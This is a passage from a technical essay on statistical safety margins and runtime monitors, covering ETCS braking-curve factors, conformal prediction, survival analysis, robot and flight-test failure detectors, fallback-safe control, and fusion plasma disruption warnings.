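K_dry allows for variation in braking performance on dry rails. It depends on a confidence level, which is the probability that a single emergency stop achieves at least the reduced rate. The company that runs the train calculates K_dry for each level, for example by simulating many stops with random variations in the brakes, and the company that manages the track chooses the level. Each company therefore controls the part of the margin it is responsible for, whereas older national systems often had margins that nobody could trace.

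Wet rails are treated differently because their physics is still extremely hard to model. K_wet comes from field tests on rails with a defined low grip, and the track manager sets M between 0 (the full wet-rail reduction) and 1 (no reduction). CEN's *Railway applications* (2025), the European standard for calculating these factors, states that K_wet covers the loss of grip only "in a limited way". So a confidence level of 99.9999999% does not cover rails more slippery than the test track. Engineers use probability for what they can measure and a fixed bad case for the rest, which is the compromise from the braking example.

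In the agency's example of a high-speed train at 300 km/h, the accepted chance of weaker braking is one in a billion. K_dry is about 0.8, K_wet is 0.893 and M is 0, so the computer relies on about 71% of the nominal braking rate. On level track, this lengthens the braking distance by 40%. With a nominal rate of 1 m/s², for instance, the distance would grow from 3.5 to 4.9 km, and a train at full speed would cover the extra 1.4 km in about 17 s. In the agency's example, where the track slopes slightly downhill, the driver gets the first indication 7.5 km before the stopping point.

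The agency warns that people often confuse the confidence level with the on-board equipment's permitted failure rate. Both are set at one in a billion, but the failure rate is *per hour* and the confidence level applies *per emergency stop*. Nobody could test the confidence level directly, since that would take billions of stops, so it rests on the model of the brakes. That model is more credible for a train than for a car because a train has many separate brakes, and the failure of one removes only a small part of the total braking force.

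Trains whose composition changes from day to day can't use stored factors. Instead, the driver or another member of staff enters a single figure for the train's braking power, and the track manager supplies general corrections whose reliability nobody has quantified. Because this method uses poorer information about the brakes, the total distance for the same three-coach train at 160 km/h is 2,464 m, which is 357 m longer than the 2,107 m with stored factors at a confidence level of one in 100 million.

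CEN applies no worst-case corrections to the ordinary service brake, because safety depends on the emergency brake alone. Even so, *ETCS Braking curves*, by the Czech signalling company AŽD, describes a train that is already braking gently and would stop 30 m before its target, but can trigger an unnecessary intervention because two assumptions in the calculation are too strict. Marek and Bartholomeus (2024) presented changes that bring the curves closer to how trains really brake. Some of these changes are already in the 2023 European specifications.

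## How well the time to violation can be bounded from data

The normal formula assumes a distribution that engineers can rarely check far into the tail, and Cantelli's inequality gives reserves that are too long for most roads. Engineers can instead use recorded test runs to compare the monitor's predictions with what happened, then choose a correction that would have covered nearly all of the past errors.

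### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns past errors into a limit on the next one. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey its uses for learned components. In the braking example, suppose engineers record 99 test approaches to an obstacle. For one moment in each approach, they work out how much the monitor overestimated the time left to act, and this overestimate is the approach's score. They then take four steps:

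1. Choose the acceptable chance ε that the limit fails, here 5%.
2. Sort the N = 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number, here 95.
4. Take the k-th score, say 0.42 s, as the correction.

In the next approach, the monitor subtracts 0.42 s from its estimate. The true time left is no shorter than this corrected estimate with a probability of at least 95%.

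If the new approach comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% probability of falling in the first 95. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution and however good the monitor's predictions are, although an erratic monitor has larger errors and therefore needs a larger correction. If no two scores are equal, the true probability exceeds the target by at most 1/(N + 1), which is one percentage point here.

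The score can also be the error in the whole time reserve. If fog both shortens the time left and slows the network, the recorded scores then include both effects, and nobody has to estimate the correlation between them. This works only if fog is as common in the test approaches as on the road.

For ε = 1%, k is 99, so the correction is the largest of the 99 errors in the data. For ε = 0.1%, k is 100, which exceeds the number of errors, so the correction is infinite and the fallback would have to take over at the start of every approach.

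### A warning 0.25 s before a load limit

Test pilots need to know when to abandon a manoeuvre in an aircraft whose behaviour is partly unknown. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that should warn the pilot at least 0.25 s before the aircraft reaches a load limit. The researchers tested it in simulation, using a linear flight model from members of the US Air Force's test pilot school. The simulated pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each. A flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. The aircraft's characteristics vary at random within a known range from flight to flight, so the same manoeuvre is safe on some flights and unsafe on others.

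For each calibration, Feldman and colleagues simulated flights until 50 had become unsafe, and took the readings from 0.25 s before each of the 50 violations. The monitor then works in three stages. A linear model uses the latest three readings, 0.05 s apart, to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 s ahead. A second stage compares this prediction with stored ones from safe and unsafe flights:

score = (distance to the nearest unsafe example)² − (distance to the nearest safe example)²

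A low score means the prediction resembles the unsafe flights. In the third stage, conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold at the k-th lowest score among the 50 unsafe flights. The pilot sees a risk value between 0 and 1 and abandons the manoeuvre if the value reaches the accepted miss rate.

Feldman and colleagues repeated the calibration with 10 separate sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested the monitors on 500 flights. They counted an unsafe flight as a miss if the monitor had not raised an alarm at least 0.25 s before the violation. The average miss rate over the 10 calibrations stayed below the accepted rate at every setting they plotted.

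Feldman and colleagues also tried four simpler monitors. Three raised more false alarms than the full method: one without the prediction stage, one that replaced it with a general method of data compression, and one that used only the current sideways acceleration. The fourth, which applied the threshold to the *predicted* sideways acceleration, did better than the full method. Its average miss rate slightly exceeded the limit in places, which they attribute to the small number of calibrations.

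A designer who can write the safety limit as a formula should therefore probably use the simpler monitor. The comparison with stored flights is meant for limits that the aircraft can't check in flight, such as one that requires a long structural calculation, but the study did not test it on any such limit.

A warning time of 0.25 s is also very short for a human fallback. The attentive model driver in UN Regulation 157 needs 1.15 s to start braking. A test pilot who is waiting for the signal may well be faster, but the 0.25 s also has to cover moving the controls and the aircraft's response. To give a warning of 1.15 s, the linear model would have to predict more than half of the two-second manoeuvre from readings that span 0.1 s.

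### How many failures a guarantee needs

The study's 50 unsafe flights per calibration limit the miss rate it can guarantee. A finite threshold exists only if k is no larger than N:

(N + 1)(1 − ε) ≤ N, so ε ≥ 1/(N + 1)

With 50 recorded failures, the lowest miss rate the method can certify is 1/51, or about 2%. To certify a miss rate of 10⁻⁵, engineers need 99,999 recorded failures. Adding safe runs doesn't lower this limit, because the method ranks only failures.

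Guaranteeing the car's limit of one late intervention in 1,000 requires 999 recorded failures. At one intervention per 1,000 hours, a single version of the software would need about a million hours on the road to produce them, and by then the engineers could have counted the violations directly. In practice, most of the failures have to come from a simulator or from deliberately difficult tests. The guarantee then applies to the kind of failures the simulator produces.

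Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, use the same arithmetic to tune a driver-warning system to miss no more than 5% of dangerous situations, with only 30 examples of them. That seems like too few, because testing a finished system on 30 situations could not establish the same thing. A system that misses 5% would detect all 30 with probability 0.95³⁰, or 21%, so a perfect score would be weak evidence.

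The 5% chance of a miss in conformal prediction is an average over both the possible dangerous situations and the possible random sets of 30 calibration examples. Some sets produce a monitor that misses 2% of dangerous situations, others one that misses 9%, and the engineers don't know which kind of set they have.

### An average over many monitors

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) object to conformal prediction mainly because it bounds the miss rate only on average across calibrations. They calibrated many monitors for a simple artificial problem with an accepted miss rate of 5%. The average miss rate was within the limit, but many individual monitors exceeded it. A company that calibrates one monitor and installs it in every car could therefore exceed the limit across its whole fleet.

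If the scoring rule is fixed before calibration, we can calculate how likely a particular monitor is to exceed the average miss rate. Setting the threshold at the largest of 50 scores guarantees an average miss rate of 1/51. A monitor misses more than that if all 50 failures come from the easier 50/51 of cases, which has a probability of (50/51)⁵⁰, or 37%. The risk remains with a less strict limit: with 50 failures and an accepted miss rate of 10%, a particular monitor has a 43% chance of missing more than 10% of failures and an 11% chance of missing more than 15%.

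Engineers can instead calculate the miss rate they can state with 95% confidence for their existing monitor. With the threshold at the largest score, this rate is the ε that solves (1 − ε)ᴺ = 0.05.

| Recorded failures | Lowest average miss rate | Miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 14.6% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.30% |
| 99,999 | 0.001% | 0.0030% |

The stronger statement requires about three times as many failures. To be 95% confident of the flight monitor's 2%, for example, engineers would need 152 failures instead of 50. That is a modest requirement for a safety case, and a manufacturer should normally meet it.

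Farid and colleagues train the whole failure predictor rather than only a threshold. Their method limits the predictor's error rate with a chosen confidence, but it needs far more data. They used 20,000 simulated environments for a small drone that avoids obstacles with a depth camera. The drone takes about 0.5 s to stop, so the predictor has to detect a coming collision at least 10 images ahead. They proved a limit of 12.8% on wrong predictions, whether misses or false alarms, and measured 10.1% in further simulations. In 30 flights with a real drone, the predictor stopped all 11 that would have ended in a crash and raised three false alarms. With only 11 such flights, the miss rate could still be as high as 24% at 95% confidence.

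They also explain why a limit on total errors can be useless for safety. In their artificial problem, when at least 87.5% of runs succeed, the predictor with the fewest errors never predicts a failure, so it misses every failure even though it is wrong in at most 12.5% of runs. They therefore also derive separate limits for misses and false alarms.

Luo and colleagues defend the average guarantee on the grounds that a single driver rarely meets more than one dangerous situation that leads to a collision, so the driver mainly needs a low chance of a miss each time. A company with a large fleet also has to consider that misses can be correlated. If one kind of low sun makes the monitor miss a danger, it may do so in hundreds of cars on the same evening. Luo and colleagues found little correlation between misses in two sets of real driving data, but this doesn't rule out a rarer shared cause.

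### When most runs end without a violation

A competent learned controller finishes most of its runs without a violation. If a robot's test stops after 60 s without a violation, the engineers know only that the time to violation is longer than 60 s. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics for times until an event, includes methods for censored data. These methods were developed largely in medicine, where many patients are still alive when a study ends.

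The simplest solution is to treat the end of every run as a violation. The true time to violation cannot be shorter, so a lower bound calculated this way is safe, but it can be too short to be useful. Suppose violations occur at random, once in 100 hours on average, and drives end at random for other reasons after an hour on average. If nothing else ended the drives, 95% would last more than 5.1 hours without a violation. If every ending counts as a violation, the bound is 3 minutes.

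Candès, Lei and Ren (2021), in *Conformalized Survival Analysis*, proved that no method can do fundamentally better for every possible distribution unless it uses some knowledge of how the runs end. Their own method uses the planned length of each run. For the robot, it would work as follows:

1. Split the runs into two halves. Use the first half to train a model that predicts, from the starting conditions, the time that 95% of runs exceed without a violation. Also use it to choose a cut-off, say 30 s.
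2. From the second half, keep the runs that the engineers had *planned* to last at least 30 s.
3. Cap each time to violation at 30 s. The engineers know this capped time for every run they kept, because a run without a violation lasted at least that long.
4. Calculate each run's score, which is the predicted time minus the capped time, and find the correction from the ranked scores as before.
5. For a new run, subtract the correction from the prediction, and never give a bound above 30 s.

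The second step selects runs by their planned length, so a run that was planned for 60 s but ended in a violation after 5 s stays in the data. If the engineers kept only the runs that actually lasted 30 s, they would discard every violation that occurred before then.

The runs that remain may still be unrepresentative. Suppose the engineers plan 90% of runs in an empty hall to last at least 30 s, but only 30% of runs in a busy one. Busy-hall runs are then too rare among those that remain, so the method gives each one three times the weight of an empty-hall run. The bound is approximately right if either the weights or the prediction model is accurate.

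Candès and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with a target of 90%. The usual survival models mostly fell short of the target, while the simplest solution gave bounds close to zero. The new method came close to 90% and gave much longer bounds. They also applied it to 14,861 people with COVID-19, of whom 484 had died, so about 97% of the survival times were censored. A learned controller that rarely fails also produces heavily censored data.

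A single cut-off suits some runs better than others. A long cut-off leaves few runs for calibration, and a short one caps every bound at a low value. *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (Gui, Hore and colleagues, 2023) lets the cut-off depend on the conditions. In the paper's simulated example, this gave longer bounds than a fixed cut-off and still came close to the target reliability.

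An upper bound on the time to violation would help designers avoid needless interventions, but it is harder to get than a lower bound. If every run stops at 60 s, the data contain nothing about what happens later, and the only upper bound that is safe for all distributions is infinity. *Two-sided conformalized survival analysis* (Holmes and Marandon, 2024) gives an upper bound only for cases that closely resemble those in which the event occurred, and gives just a lower bound for the rest.

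The most serious difficulty for learned controllers is the assumption about why runs end. Candès and colleagues require the planned length to be unrelated to the time to violation among runs with the same recorded conditions. A safety driver breaks this assumption by taking over because a collision looks close. The method treats the takeover like an ordinary end of a test, so the bound comes out too long. The same happens if a monitor ends the run. Engineers can instead count every intervention as a violation, which gives a shorter bound that stays valid whatever the reason for the intervention.

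The method would be more useful for a monitor if engineers also replayed each recorded run to find the last moment at which the fallback would still have worked, and used that moment as the event. The method would then give a lower bound on the time left to act, and the designer would only have to subtract the reaction time. Engineers would also need to account for repeated checks, because the guarantee covers one prediction per run and a monitor makes a new one every few milliseconds.

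### Misses or false alarms

A guarantee for one kind of error is of little use unless tests also show an acceptable rate of the other. The flight monitor's guarantee covers misses, but the guarantees for many robot monitors cover false alarms.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for vision-language-action models, which often succeed in only 30% to 60% of attempts at an unfamiliar task. At each step, a small network computes a failure score from the model's internal signals. The alarm threshold changes during the run because scores that are normal late in a task may be unusual at the start. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from successful runs, so that a new successful run stays below it at every step with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee limits false alarms but does not bound how many failures the detector misses or how late it detects them.

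The researchers tested the detector with several robot models in simulation and on a real arm with 13 tasks. On simulated tasks absent from its training, the better of two versions gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one in 78% of pairs, compared with 74% for the best alternative. Guessing would give 50%. The calibration runs came from familiar tasks, so the limit on false alarms does not strictly apply to unfamiliar ones. Failure here means an unfinished task, such as when a cup slips out of the gripper. For a safety function, engineers would have to define failure as a violation and require the alarm to come at least one reaction time before it.

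Cao and colleagues' monitor for learned barrier certificates also limits false alarms, and it needs no calibration runs. But an alarm counts as false only if the certificate's condition still holds. In one of their simulated systems, a disturbance made the certificate invalid without pushing the system out of its safe set, and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of the runs. These alarms were correct under this definition, but stopping the machine each time would have been unnecessary.

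| Monitor | Calibration data | Error the guarantee limits | Error it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | Unsafe flights | No alarm by 0.25 s before the violation | False alarms |
| *SAFE* | Successful robot runs | Any alarm during a successful run | Missed and late alarms |
| Cao and colleagues | None | Any alarm while the certificate's condition holds | Missed and late alarms, and needless stops once the condition fails |

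The robot experiment by Cao and colleagues gives an idea of how much limiting false alarms increases misses. They ran a vision-language-action policy 180 times with faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand, and stopped the arm when the monitor raised an alarm. The table compares the settings for early alarms.

| Setting | Limit on false alarms per run | Runs in which the arm left its permitted space |
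|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 83 |
| Early alarms harder | 10% | 65 |
| Same threshold throughout | 10% | 40 |
| Early alarms easier | 27% | 19 |

The best result in the table thus comes with a limit of 27%, not 10%, although the monitor raised no alarm in any of the runs without a fault. In some of the remaining violations, the arm left its space within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence. No choice of statistical limit would help much with violations that fast. Catching them requires a direct check of the arm's position and speed, as in a Simplex monitor.

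### Triggering a fallback when the camera fails

A guarantee about alarms is of little use if the fallback no longer works when the alarm comes. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) designed the monitor and the fallback together in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. In one of their simulations, as in the earlier runway tests, an aircraft taxis using a network that estimates its position from camera images. The network was trained on images taken on clear mornings. When rain starts after 20 s, the position estimates fail immediately, and the aircraft leaves the runway in all 20 runs.

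The controller makes two plans at every step, one that continues the task and one that reaches a safe state without using the camera. Both plans begin with the same command, so the second is still available if the camera fails at the next step. In another simulation, a drone has to cross a busy road, and its fallback is to land. It slows down at the edge until it finds a way across that always keeps a landing place within reach. A drone that looked for a landing place only after its camera failed came down on the road.

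An anomaly detector, which measures how unusual the camera images are, triggers the fallback. Its readings within one run depend on each other, so they can't count as separate examples for conformal prediction. Sinha and colleagues therefore take only one moment from each calibration run, the first at which the position error exceeds what the controller can tolerate. The alarm must have come by then. With A for the number of calibration runs that contain such an error, and δ for the chosen setting of the monitor:

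chance of a miss ≤ δ + 1/(A + 1) + D

The last term, D, measures how much conditions have changed since calibration. It is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. With 99 recorded errors and δ = 4%, the limit is 5% if nothing has changed. Suppose that, on a new runway, one error in ten comes from a kind of glare that never occurred during calibration. D is then at least 0.1, and the limit rises to at least 15%. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate D accurately without further assumptions, so after an unexpected change the engineers no longer know what the monitor guarantees.

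Some changes are predictable, however, as when a company that trained its network on American runways is about to operate in Europe. It can calibrate the monitor by running trials there with the same controller and a supervisor that has access to the aircraft's true position and triggers the fallback when necessary. If conditions stay the same after the trials, D is zero and the guarantee holds again. In the taxiing simulations, calibrating the monitor this way took far fewer examples than training the network. The trials still have to produce enough errors, at least 20 for a limit of 5%.

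### Warnings of plasma disruptions

Predicting disruptions in fusion research involves most of these difficulties. In a disruption, the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine, suddenly loses confinement, and the resulting heat and magnetic forces can damage the machine. A mitigation system can reduce the damage by firing frozen pellets into the plasma to radiate much of the heat away evenly. A predictor, often a learned one, must give the warning early enough for the system to fire before the disruption.

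The required warning time is a sum of delays, like a car's reaction time. Suppose, for illustration, that measurement and inference take 2 ms, confirmation takes 3 ms and the firing mechanism takes 5 ms. A pellet travelling 6 m at 300 m/s takes another 20 ms, for a total of 30 ms. Faster computing could save only a small part of this. The predictor's detection rate alone can also be misleading. If it detects 99% of disruptions but one in ten of its warnings comes less than 30 ms ahead, it fails to give enough warning for about 11% of disruptions.

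Survival analysis suits this problem because most plasma pulses end as planned, without a disruption. A survival-based predictor estimates the hazard rate, which is the chance of a disruption per unit of time given that none has happened yet. If the hazard rate h stays constant for a short time t:

chance of a disruption within t = 1 − e^(−h × t)

At a hazard rate of 2 per second, the chance of a disruption within the next 100 ms is 18%. The chance of one within the next 30 ms is 5.8%, and a warning given now would be too late for those disruptions if the mitigation system needs 30 ms to act. If it needs 50 ms, the chance of a disruption that comes too soon rises to 9.5%. A predictor of the hazard rate gives all of these probabilities, whereas a classifier trained to recognise "disruption within 100 ms" gives only the first. The alarm threshold therefore has to be low enough to trigger mitigation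 while most of the risk still lies beyond the reaction time, even though a false alarm ends the pulse.

Conformalized survival analysis requires the planned length of a pulse to have little to do with its stability, which is usually the case. Pulses that operators end early because the plasma looks unstable break this requirement, as the safety driver's takeovers do. Engineers could count these pulses as disruptions to keep the bound safe.

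Recording enough disruptions is harder, because each one may cause damage on a large machine. Guaranteeing an average miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 recorded disruptions, and guaranteeing that rate for a particular predictor with 95% confidence requires at least 299. A smaller tokamak can supply more disruptions at less risk, but its plasma behaves differently, so the unknown term D applies again. With 19 disruptions of its own, a new machine could support an average miss rate of 5% if it keeps operating in the same way.
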